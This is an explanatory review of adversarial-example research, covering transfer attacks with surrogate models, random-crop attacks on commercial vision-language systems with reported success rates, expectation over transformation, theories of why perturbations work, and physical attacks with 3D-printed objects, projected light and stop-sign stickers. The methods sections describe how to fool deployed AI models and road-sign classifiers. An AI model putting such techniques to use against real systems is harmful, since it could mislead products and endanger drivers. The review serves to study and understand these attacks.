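In Kurakin and colleagues' photographs, one large step survived better than many small ones, but in most of Wu and colleagues' pairs of networks, the five-step attack transferred better than the one-step attack. One step did better only when pictures made for VGG networks were tried on other families of network. Finer optimisation may help as long as the two networks are similar enough to share the details it exploits.

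An attacker can improve his chances by using several surrogates. In the version Wu and colleagues describe, he averages the outputs of Q models with equal weights and optimises the picture against this average. As with random zooms, a pattern that exploits a quirk of one model does little to the average, so the optimisation favours patterns that work on all the models. These patterns may also work on another model.

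Wu and colleagues propose a method that needs only one surrogate. They compute the gradient for many copies of the picture, each with random noise added, and average the results. They point out that this is nearly EOT with noise as the only transformation, but they use it to fool other models rather than to make the altered image survive noise. The averaging smooths out small irregularities in the surrogate's loss that another model probably doesn't share.

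Adding more models does not always help. Liu and colleagues tested TACO, an earlier object-painting method that combines the losses of several similar detectors with equal weight. When they replaced those detectors with very different ones, the pattern transferred less well than one from a method that used a single model. They attribute this to gradients that cancel out, as happens when two views conflict. Models whose gradients nearly agree add little new information, so Liu and colleagues look for a set of models whose gradients neither conflict too much nor agree too closely. They then adjust the remaining conflicting gradients before combining them.

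### Random crops against commercial models

Commercial systems such as GPT and Claude answer in sentences instead of choosing among a thousand labels, so *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a target picture in place of a target label. Because the systems' owners don't publish the weights, the attack used three versions of CLIP as surrogates. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content, and the attack changes the original picture until its numbers resemble those of the target picture.

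At each of 300 steps, the program cuts a random piece covering between half and all of the altered picture's area and enlarges it to full size. It does the same with the target picture, measures how similar the two pieces are using the three CLIP models, and changes the altered picture's pixels to increase the average similarity. Cutting out half the area and enlarging it zooms in by a factor of about 1.4 and shifts the view. The method is close to EOT with one view per step, but its purpose is transfer to other models.

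Li and colleagues tested 100 pictures on each system, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. They counted an attack as successful if another language model judged the system's descriptions of the altered picture and the target to be similar enough. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, but 78% on Gemini 2.0, 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The "over 90%" in the paper's full title is therefore true only of OpenAI's models. The similarity threshold was also lenient. On GPT-4o, only 13% of the descriptions contained every keyword that people had assigned to the target.

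The crops were essential. When Li and colleagues compared whole pictures instead, the altered picture matched the target most closely on the surrogates, but most attacks on the commercial systems failed. This looks like the overfitting seen with fixed zooms, except that here the picture is overfitted to the surrogates. Random rotations and shifts also gave decent results, but random colour changes did much worse. Using one surrogate instead of three cut the success rate by 40%.

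Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that with this method, the gradients from two crops pointed in almost unrelated directions even when the crops overlapped heavily. The surrogates are vision transformers, which divide a picture into a fixed grid of squares, so a slight shift changes the contents of every square. A step based on one crop is therefore largely noise.

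Their remedy is to average ten crops per step. They give a bound for how much of the variance remains with K crops, if ρ is the average correlation between the crops' errors:

remaining share ≤ 1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K

If ρ were 0.1, ten crops would leave at most 19% of the variance and a hundred crops 11%, so the first ten give most of the benefit. They also use four CLIP models that divide the picture into squares of different sizes, add two pictures similar to the target as further targets, and carry over part of the gradient from earlier steps. The table compares the success rates of the two methods, again with a budget of 16 levels.

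| Model | Li and colleagues' method, 100 pairs | Zhao and colleagues' method, 100 pairs | Li and colleagues' method, 1,000 pairs | Zhao and colleagues' method, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |
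| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

AttackVLM, an older method that compares whole images using one surrogate, succeeded in at most 5% of cases on any of the six models. Using crops and several surrogates together therefore makes a large difference against current systems.

The contribution of the extra crops is less certain. When Zhao and colleagues went back to one crop per step and kept everything else, success fell from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna. The 14-point drop on Luna, measured on 100 pictures, could be partly chance, because what appears to be the same full method scored 76%, 72% and 58% on Luna in three of their tables. Adding two surrogates of other types raised success on all three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points.

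Newer systems are not always harder to fool. Li and colleagues' method did much worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-4o, but much better on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different judges.

Success also depends heavily on the budget. With a budget of 4 brightness levels instead of 16, Zhao and colleagues succeeded in only 13% of cases on GPT-6 Astra and 20% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in 57% on Grok 4.7. At 16 levels, people told to look for altered pictures recognised 42% of them and wrongly suspected 2% of the unaltered ones. A casual viewer would therefore often miss an alteration strong enough to transfer.

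Both groups used crops to help the alteration fool other models, but they measured success on the whole altered picture, not on turned or enlarged views of it. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples hints that the effect can survive zooming in. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom into a picture while it reasons, marked the centre of the altered picture as uncertain and enlarged it, but its final answer still resembled the target.

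## Why a single alteration can work across a whole set of views

EOT finds alterations that work in most of a wide range of views, but it doesn't explain why they exist. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the number of pixels in a picture, the geometry of the classifier, and what the altered pixels depict. These explanations may all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about whether an alteration will also work on views the attacker never sampled, on other networks, and on people.

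### Room to manoeuvre

A picture for Inception v3 has 268,203 adjustable values, and each view adds only one requirement, that the target label score high enough. A small perturbation δ changes the score in view i by roughly gᵢ·δ, where gᵢ is the gradient of that score with respect to the original picture's pixels. With 1,000 views, the attacker has 1,000 conditions and 268,203 unknowns. If no gradient is a linear combination of the others, then for any 1,000 score changes the attacker chooses, there is a δ that produces them.

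That δ may be far too large for the budget, though. In a two-pixel picture, for example, the gradients might be (3, −1) in one view and (−3, 1.1) in another. An attacker can raise the score by 1 in the first view alone by changing each pixel by only 0.25. Raising it by 1 in both views takes a perturbation of (7, 20), whose larger value is 80 times as big, because the two gradients point in almost opposite directions. If they were exactly opposite, no perturbation would work. The argument therefore needs a premise about how the gradients relate, which doesn't follow from the number of pixels.

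We can roughly estimate how much agreement between views is enough. Suppose the gradients of k views are unrelated, and the attacker changes every pixel value by the full budget, following the sign of the average gradient. Each view then gets about 1/√k of the gain available from attacking that view alone. Athalye's first "guacamole" cat reached 99% in a single view with a budget of 2/255, and a budget of 0.05 is about 6.4 times as large. By this estimate, 0.05 would be enough for about 40 unrelated views (6.4² ≈ 41), far fewer than the 80,000 in the grid of zooms and angles considered earlier.

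If the gradients have an average correlation of ρ, each view instead gets this share of the single-view gain:

√(1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k)

As k grows, the share approaches √ρ. With a correlation of only 0.025, about 16% remains however many views there are, and a budget 6.4 times as large would just make up for the loss. Real networks aren't linear over such distances, so these figures are only a guide, but slight agreement between the views seems to matter much more than a few hundred thousand spare pixel values.

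An alteration should have somewhat similar effects in nearby views, at least if its pattern is coarse. In the made-up classifier, coarse patterns kept most of their effect after a small shift. Zhao and colleagues found almost no relation between the gradients of overlapping crops, but there may still be a correlation of a few hundredths.

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, reach a similar conclusion for perturbations that must work on many pictures. They restrict the attacker to a small set of directions and calculate a minimum success rate for the attack. This minimum depends on the classifier's margin (its output divided by the length of its gradient) and on how well the permitted directions line up with the gradients. A few well-aligned directions can therefore be enough to fool the classifier on many pictures.

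Counting pixels also doesn't explain why an image works in views that the attacker never sampled. It better explains Athalye and Sutskever's image made for five fixed zoom levels, which failed at the levels in between, than the images that work across a whole range.

### Directions that many pictures share

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of pictures for which two labels tie for the highest score. The shortest way across the boundary is at right angles to it, a direction called the normal. If the normals near different photographs were unrelated, one small perturbation could hardly push most photographs across. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore examined the normals to explain why their universal perturbations work.

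"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed the smallest successful perturbation for each of many photographs, which points along the normal to the classifier's decision boundary. It scaled these perturbations to the same length and calculated the singular values of the collection, which measure how much of it lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The singular values fall slowly for random vectors, but they fell quickly for the normals of CaffeNet, one of the six networks tested. Most of these normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than a picture has pixel values.

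To test this, they picked a random direction from the subspace spanned by the top 100 singular vectors and added it to new photographs. This perturbation had a length of 2,000, about 4% of an average picture's, and changed the labels of nearly 38% of the photographs. A random direction from the whole space changed 10%, and the perturbation from their algorithm changed 85%. The subspace therefore explains part of the algorithm's success, and the rest comes from choosing a good direction within it.

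*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) finds that universal perturbations follow common directions along which the decision boundary is positively curved, meaning that it bends towards the photograph, so a sideways step also crosses it. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that models with curved boundaries explain universal perturbations better than models with flat ones. But *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes decision boundaries as largely linear, and concludes in at least one case that the perturbations for individual pictures don't lie in a small subspace. The geometry may well differ between networks and sets of images.

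Extending this explanation from many photographs to many views of one photograph takes a further step. Views of a cat are pictures too, so the normals near them probably lie close to the same subspace. But a zoom enlarges the perturbation along with the cat, so both the δ the network receives at 1x and the enlarged δ it receives at 1.3x have to point in an effective direction. The subspace would therefore have to contain enlarged, turned and shifted copies of some of its own patterns. A universal perturbation made for one fixed position doesn't have to meet this condition.

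The little direct evidence there is counts against this idea. In preliminary experiments by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, universal perturbations did not withstand transformations, which rules out the simplest version, in which any shared direction would also work across views. A few directions in the subspace might still work, and EOT might be finding them. Another mismatch is that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' normals lead to whichever label is nearest, whereas OpenAI's cat image had to be classified as "desktop computer" in every view.

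The account also leaves open why the directions are shared. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes two findings that suggest an answer. The first is that networks are vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify well. In the second, researchers gave a network a photograph, a universal perturbation, and the two combined. The outputs for the combination correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and only weakly with those for the photograph, so the network responded to the faint pattern as though it were the main object in the scene.

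By contrast, Luo and colleagues had found that the effect of a perturbation made for a single picture was unrelated to the score the perturbation received alone. So a universal perturbation may contain a pattern that the network recognises without any photograph, while one made for a single photograph and view may work only in combination with that photograph.

### Patterns that resemble the target

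A network trained to recognise computers at many sizes and angles should also respond to a computer-like pattern across that range. Luo and colleagues blamed failed attacks partly on perturbations being unlike anything in the training photographs. A perturbation that looks like a computer should avoid this problem. It should also work at zooms the attacker never sampled, and other networks trained on similar photographs should respond to it.

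The classifier's other wrong labels fit this account. When it didn't label Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues' altered turtle "rifle", it most often chose "revolver", "holster" or "assault rifle". They also altered a baseball to be classified as "espresso", and the classifier sometimes labeled it "coffee" or "bakery" instead. In most views where the attack missed its target label, the classifier still didn't give the correct one.

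These near misses make it less likely that the attack exploits something peculiar to one label. They don't prove that the turtle has anything on it that looks like a gun to a person. A network computes all thousand scores from the same internal features, so labels for similar things tend to rise together. A pattern that raised "rifle" through some invisible quirk of the gun-related features would raise "revolver" too.

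In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues compared three well-known images by eye. They saw no meaningful structure in the perturbation of an adversarial panda made for one model and one view. They saw computer-like features in OpenAI's cat and toaster-like features in Brown and colleagues' patch. However, they knew the target labels when they looked, and three images are a very small sample.

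They also raise a problem with relying on such resemblances. An alteration that adds enough of the target may turn the picture into a real example of the target class, which would make the classifier's new label correct. Pasting a photograph of a computer over the cat, for instance, would also produce the label "desktop computer" at many zooms. They answer that people with unlimited time still generally gave their altered pictures the original label. OpenAI's altered cat is also still plainly a cat, but it may be closer to a picture of a computer than the original was.

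Resemblance alone can't fully explain the effect, because Brown and colleagues' patch was far more effective than an ordinary toaster picture of the same size. If the patch contains toaster features, they must be in a form that activates the network more strongly than a toaster does.

### What people see in 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues then tested whether adversarial patterns affect people. They optimised each picture to fool ten networks at once, and gave each network a first layer that blurred the image in the way human vision blurs away from the centre of focus. The perturbations reached 32 brightness levels out of 255, which was visible but left the object recognisable. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time on two networks that the team had not used to make the pictures.

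Thirty-eight people saw pictures on a screen for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions). A burst of random patterns followed each picture to cut the viewing short. They then pressed one of two buttons, labelled "cat" or "dog" in some sessions and spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage, in others. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it degraded the picture by the same amount. The flipped version changed the test networks' answers less than 1.5% of the time.

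The table shows how many people were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on each kind of comparison picture. Some people took part in more than one group.

| Group | People | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with flipped perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

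The shares of people in the last column are 63%, 67% and 72%. They should be about 50% if the perturbation only degraded the picture. Averaged over all trials, the difference from the flipped version was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane altered towards "dog". In all three groups, they chose the attacker's label more often than chance. This is better evidence for target features than the errors are, because a perturbation that only made pictures harder to see would not favour one wrong answer. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

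The experiment supports the idea that averaging brings out patterns people respond to, but it averaged over networks, not views. In an informal check on one cat picture, the alteration looked markedly less like a dog when the researchers used fewer networks. The flipped control suggests that much of the effect probably came from reshaping the animal already in the picture. If the perturbation had been a free-standing faint dog, turning it upside down might have weakened its effect, but hardly to under 1.5%. The researchers also noticed broken edges, new texture boundaries and changed textures, which fits this explanation. Zooming scales the perturbation and the animal together, so such reshaping could survive a zoom.

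### Useful patterns that people don't notice

A pattern can belong to the target class without looking like it to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks learn many such patterns, since training rewards anything that predicts the label. In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, with an average of zero over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

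E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ within his budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose the average agreement with the correct label is 0.8 for an ear detector and 0.3 for a faint texture, and an attacker can lower the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.5. The ear detector still agrees with the label, at 0.7, but the texture now indicates the wrong class, at −0.2. Relying on this useful but non-robust feature makes a network more accurate on ordinary photographs but easier to attack.

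The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether perturbations contain features that help identify real objects. The researchers chose a random target label for each training picture and altered the picture slightly until a standard network gave it that label. They then stored each picture with its target label, so a photograph that still plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified ordinary, unaltered test pictures with good accuracy, so it must have learned something about real cats from perturbations aimed at "cat".

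In a stricter version, they changed the labels according to a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, got the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible animals would then do badly on the test pictures. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and again found that the networks learned to classify ordinary pictures.

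Crawford and colleagues had less success with a companion experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove non-robust features from the training pictures. With an attack budget of 8/255, a network trained on the filtered pictures labelled only 2.0% correctly under attack, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on attacked pictures. They conclude that the filtered pictures still contain non-robust features. The filtering failed to isolate the features people can see, but the experiment with wrong labels doesn't depend on the filtering.

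If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an image could keep fooling a classifier as the view changes without containing any computer-like shapes. Objects appear in training photographs at many positions and sizes, and researchers often crop and rotate the photographs at random. A faint texture that vanished after a small shift would help little in training, so the textures a network learns should mostly survive small shifts.

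### Ordinary attacks that survive, and bugs that don't

Crawford and colleagues tested this prediction on networks for small images. They trained a network with random mirroring, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Then they made targeted adversarial images with a budget of 16/255, without including these transformations in the attack. When they applied the transformations to the finished images, the images kept the target label 95.1% of the time and returned to the correct label 4.5% of the time.

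They also made images that fooled the network but not others trained in the same way from different random starting weights. They call these images "bugs" because the images seem to exploit accidents of one training run. After the same transformations, the bugs kept the target label only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct one 85.7% of the time. Networks trained on such images, labelled with their targets, didn't learn to classify ordinary pictures. So the patterns that survived transformation tended to be the ones that carried information about the target class.

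There is some reason for caution, because an image that must fool one network but not the others has to meet an extra condition. It may therefore end up barely across the decision boundary, where almost any change would stop it from fooling the network. Crawford and colleagues themselves expect a continuum between bugs and useful features.

The 95.1% also seems inconsistent with the failure of ordinary adversarial images after a zoom of 1.002 or a one-pixel shift. The size of the perturbation may explain much of the difference. Crawford and colleagues found that a sizable share of the successful images were bugs at small perturbation budgets, but that most relied on features above some threshold. Luo and colleagues and Graese and colleagues used attacks that stopped at the smallest sufficient perturbation, which would favour bugs. The training transformations also matter, because Crawford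 and colleagues tested the images under the same changes their network had learned to tolerate.

Bugs also appear to have a separate cause. Crawford and colleagues link them to sharpness, meaning that the network's loss shifts abruptly with small changes. Training that looks for flatter solutions protected their networks specifically against bugs. EOT may work partly by steering the attacker away from these spots, since a gain that disappears after a slight movement adds little to an average. This alone would make an image tolerant of small movements, but it wouldn't explain near misses such as "revolver".

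### The dispute over invisible features

Ilyas and colleagues accept that other kinds of adversarial example exist. They cite a construction by Preetum Nakkiran that fools a network without using features that generalise, and they say their results don't exclude other causes. The dispute is more about what non-robust features are and whether people could learn to see them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes the patterns in adversarial perturbations as always noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) differs in part, distinguishing patterns that are accidents of a data set from small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with visible ones, as a patch of fur texture might occur with the outline of a cat. A perturbation contains only the small pattern, so it looks stranger than the feature it triggers.

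*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, reports an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label from the options at a rate well above chance. Whether people can see a feature may therefore depend on how they are asked. The paper also suggests that people may miss some features because their eyesight is too coarse or they can't take in a fine pattern across a whole picture, and it raises the question of whether people would use such features if they could recognise them.

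The classifier could therefore be responding to both visible and invisible computer features in the cat image. A wide range of zooms would remove the finest patterns, because the classifier blurs them in some views, and leave coarser ones that people are more likely to notice.

### Recognisable pictures from several resolutions

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) shows how much the form of a search affects its result. Fort and Whitaker start without a photograph and search for an image that CLIP scores as a close match to a written description. Adjusting the pixels directly produces an image that scores well but looks like noise to a person. They therefore build the image as a sum of layers, from a single coloured square (1 × 1) to a full 224 × 224 grid, each enlarged to the same size, and adjust all the layers together.

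The layers make broad shapes grow faster than fine patterns. The gradient for one coarse square is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels it covers. The square changes strongly if those pixels should all become brighter or all become darker, but if half should become brighter and half darker, as in a fine checkerboard, the sum is zero and the square stays as it is. Fine patterns can still develop in the full-size layer.

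At each step, Fort and Whitaker also average over three CLIP models and over 32 versions of the picture with random noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels, a quarter of its width. After 100 steps, the results are recognisable volcanoes, city skylines and flags, and their mix of coarse and fine detail follows the same statistical pattern as in natural photographs. Optimising a picture to match a description with CLIP also tends to write the description into the picture, so they had to penalise writing.

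One comparison is directly relevant to EOT. With shifts, noise and several models but no layers, the search produced some structure but no coherent picture. Averaging over views and models therefore brought the result closer to a recognisable picture, and adding the layers produced most of the remaining improvement. Fort and Whitaker judged this by eye from a single example. Their search also had no perturbation budget, so it could draw a whole scene, whereas OpenAI's attack had to leave a cat in place.

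*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) later adopted the method because ordinary pixel optimisation can exploit quirks of one model and produce pictures that transfer poorly. Fort and Whitaker also mention early signs that attacks on a classifier that combines several resolutions often change the picture in ways people can interpret. But they can't fully explain why layers prevent noise-like solutions, and some CLIP models gave particularly bad pictures for no obvious reason. This suggests that a model's ability to recognise objects isn't enough to produce recognisable pictures.

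Ilyas and colleagues object to methods that make a network's workings look sensible by favouring patterns people like, because these methods hide other patterns that the network uses. Their objection may be a reason for more scepticism here, since random zooms and coarse layers also favour some patterns over others. The computer-like shapes in OpenAI's cat are evidence of which patterns survive zooming, but the classifier may rely on different ones when it labels an ordinary photograph of a computer.

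### Observations that would separate the explanations

A researcher could repeat the training experiment by Ilyas and colleagues with EOT images. They would alter thousands of pictures towards random targets, label them with those targets, and train a new network on them. If that network then recognised computers in unaltered photos, the alterations would have to contain features of computers, whether or not people could see them. If it learned nothing useful, EOT would more likely be exploiting quirks of the original network that happen to persist across the sampled views.

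Testing the image at zooms outside the optimised range would also help. If the attacker only found pixel changes that work on the sampled views, an image optimised for zooms up to 1.4x should fail soon after that point. If the image contains features of a computer, its success should decline more gradually, roughly as recognition of a real computer does at the same zooms.

To test the shared subspace explanation, one could repeat Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' calculation with gradients from many views of one picture, each mapped back to the original pixels. If the singular values fell slowly, that would be evidence against shared directions. If they fell quickly, either shared directions or target features could be the reason, so the researcher would have to compare targets. If the same hundred directions worked for both "desktop computer" and "guacamole", the cause would lie in the general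 geometry of the classifier. Target features would be the better explanation if each target needed its own directions.

Settling whether the features are visible requires people to guess the target from ordinary adversarial images and from EOT images with perturbations of the same size. The sizes must match because EOT generally needs larger perturbations, and larger perturbations may look more like the target even when the attacker optimises for a single view.

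## Printed pictures, solid objects and moving cameras

The 96.4% average for EOT's 1,000 flat photographs comes from a test that only simulated printing and photographing them, using five transformations. Athalye and Sutskever tested real prints for the first version of their paper, in July 2017, by filming altered pictures of cats with a phone. In October, labsix, the group behind the later versions, announced printouts that fool the network "at any angle". A film can show that an alteration survives printing and filming, but a comparison with the 96.4% would require counting how many frames fool the network at known angles. The 2018 version gives such counts only for solid objects.

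A flat print has no side or back view of the cat, so "any angle" can be literally true only of a solid object.

### Painting a solid object

To attack from every side, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues leave an object's shape alone and change its texture, the flat image that a 3D program wraps around the shape. The texture is now x, and the transformation t places the object in some pose and renders it. For a fixed pose and fixed lighting, each pixel of the rendered view is a blend of a few texture pixels, so the whole view is

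t(x) = Mx + b

The matrix M records how much each texture pixel contributes to each pixel of the view, and b holds the background. An ordinary renderer computes which point of the texture each screen pixel shows. The group modified one to output those coordinates and built M from them, so they never had to differentiate the renderer. Turning the object changes M and b, so the program recomputes them for every new pose. The rest of the EOT loop is the same as for a flat picture.

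A texture pixel on the far side of the object does not appear in the image, so it gets no gradient from that view. On a ball, each spot faces a distant camera in half of all orientations. An image therefore shows at most half of the paint, and whichever half is visible has to produce the target label on its own. This is probably one reason why solid objects needed much larger colour changes than flat photographs.

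For objects that they meant to print, the group added lighting, camera noise and printing errors to the distribution:

| Transformation | Range |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Any |
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 units |
| Sideways and vertical shift | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Brightness, multiplied by | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Brightness, added | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied by | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Each colour channel, added | −0.15 to 0.15 |
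| Standard deviation of camera noise | 0 to 0.1 |

Multiplying the view by a constant and adding another constant leaves it a linear function of the texture, so these effects hardly complicate the gradient. The ranges for the colour channels are wide because full-colour 3D printing was inaccurate and varied from one print to the next. Sharif and colleagues had handled this problem for their eyeglass frames with a map of the colours their printer could produce. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues instead looked for a texture that works under any colour error within these ranges. They expect a better printer would have let them make smaller changes.

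The farthest camera position is only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, whereas the flat photographs varied in scale by a factor of about 1.6. It is fair to describe this distribution as "regardless of angle", but not as "regardless of zoom". Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), of the Illinois group, also noticed this and in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* describe the objects as misclassified from different angles "at a roughly fixed distance".

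### Two hundred simulated objects and two real ones

The group first tested the method in simulation, without the printing and camera effects. They took ten 3D models (a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi) and chose 20 random target labels for each. They tested the resulting 200 textures in 100 random poses each. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label in 83.4% of poses and the correct label in 1.1%. With the original textures, it gave the target label in 0.01% of poses and the correct label in 68.8%.

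Results varied widely between objects, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the flat photographs. Little of that variation came from testing only 100 poses. Most of the textures worked very well, but a minority did badly. The group tried only four values of λ, the weight on keeping the change small, for each object and target, and more careful tuning might have fixed some of the failures.

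They then had two objects printed, a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso", both targets chosen at random. They took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time, so the texture caused the errors. The results are strong for an attack that has to work after the object is printed and then photographed in a real room, but they come from one print of each object. The photographers also chose the viewpoints by hand, and the group avoids calling them random. Someone who photographed the baseball mainly from the side where the attack is weaker would get a figure lower than 59%. labsix's announcement that the baseball "classifies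 as an espresso at every angle" considerably overstates the result.

The turtle and the baseball also fooled the classifier in some conditions that the group had not included in the optimisation. The simulated backgrounds were plain colours, but labsix showed the turtle working in front of an underwater scene and the baseball working in a baseball mitt. These are a few selected photographs, so they show that the attack can work against a realistic background, but not how often it fails there.

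### Light instead of paint

An attacker can also shine a pattern onto an object without altering the object itself. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) do this with an ordinary projector, and their experiment tests how the number of views affects the result. They photograph a scene from 18 positions under several projected patterns and fit a 3D model of its shape, its surfaces and the projector's light. The model is differentiable, so they can compute how changing each pixel of the pattern would affect each view. They then optimise one faint pattern over all 18 views and three classifiers: Inception v3 and two newer networks, ViT and ConvNeXt V2. They project this pattern onto the real scene and photograph the scene from 20 new positions.

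In three scenes they repeated the attack with fewer views. These are average success rates in the new positions:

| Views used in the optimisation | Any wrong label | The target label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

Like Athalye and Sutskever's five zoom levels, these views are fixed, but adding more of them steadily improved success at positions the optimiser had never used. The average colour change in the photographs also rose by about a tenth, as expected, since a wider range of views requires a larger perturbation.

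The target-label column is safer to rely on than the untargeted one. Han, Deng and Huang count an untargeted attack as successful whenever the label differs from the one the classifier gave most often under plain light, even if an awkward viewpoint would have caused the error anyway.

Success depended heavily on the scene. With 18 views, the pattern produced the target label 51.5% of the time in these three scenes, but only 32.0% in the five scenes of the main experiment. In those five scenes, the two earlier methods, which optimise for a single view, succeeded 7.2% and 18.8% of the time. In one scene, no method made the classifier label a teddy bear as "sunscreen". Dark surfaces and leafy plants also caused problems, because the 3D model needs clear reflections and matching points in different photographs.

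The pattern also no longer lines up with the object if the object moves even slightly, and preparing an attack takes about an hour per scene. The paper lists coordinates for only one set of test positions, which range from 57 degrees left to 47 degrees right but only from 0.63 to 0.75 metres away. As with the turtle, the angle varies widely but the distance hardly changes. When a car approaches a sign, by contrast, the distance shrinks from tens of metres to a few, while the angle changes little until the end.

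### What a detector does differently

The turtle and the projected patterns were attacks on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. In the view from a car's camera, a sign may fill only a hundredth of the frame, so the software first has to find it using a detector. The detector Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing many rectangular boxes that might contain something, then labeling each box and adjusting its edges. YOLO, another detector, divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts boxes and labels from features that may lie well outside the box.

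Neither places its boxes exactly. Researchers score a box by its overlap with the true one:

overlap = area shared by both boxes / area covered by either box

A common threshold for a correct detection is a score of 0.5, where the score is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width scores exactly 0.5, since the two boxes share two-thirds of a box's area and together cover four-thirds. The part of the detector that names the object may therefore receive an image in which the sign is well off centre, with some background on one side. A pattern on the sign has to keep working despite these shifts as well as the camera's movement.

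An attack must also fool Faster R-CNN on many boxes. The detector may cover one sign with several proposed boxes of different sizes and shapes, and it can still report the sign correctly if it classifies even one of them as "stop sign".

### Stickers on road signs

While Athalye's group worked on cats and turtles, Evtimov, Eykholt and others were attacking road signs. In the version that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, presented at a computer-vision conference, they look for the perturbation δ that solves this:

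minimise λ‖mask · δ‖ + NPS + E[loss(target, xᵢ + Tᵢ(mask · δ))]

The mask confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, such as patches that look like graffiti. To choose them, the group first ran the optimiser over the whole sign, favouring solutions that change few pixels, and then put the mask where the changes were concentrated. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't produce. The last term is an average over views, as in EOT, but many of the xᵢ are real photographs of a sign at different distances, angles and light levels. Tᵢ moves the perturbation to match the sign's position in each photograph.

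The two groups disagreed about those photographs. Eykholt and colleagues argue that simulated transformations can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues reply that collecting photographs is expensive, sometimes infeasible, and does not obviously extend to solid objects, for which no simple formula links the paint to the picture. Both points seem right, and a flat road sign is the easiest case for the photographic method.

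The group built two sign classifiers. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 kinds of American sign and was right 91% of the time on its test set. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs plus American stop signs, was right 95.7% of the time. The group altered stop signs with the aim of having them classified as speed-limit signs. They photographed the altered signs from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away, at up to 60 degrees off centre when close. They also filmed some of the signs from a car that started about 76 metres away and drove at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth frame.

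| Alteration and classifier | Target label from 15 positions | Target label in frames from the car |
|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign, LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers, LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers, LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers, GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

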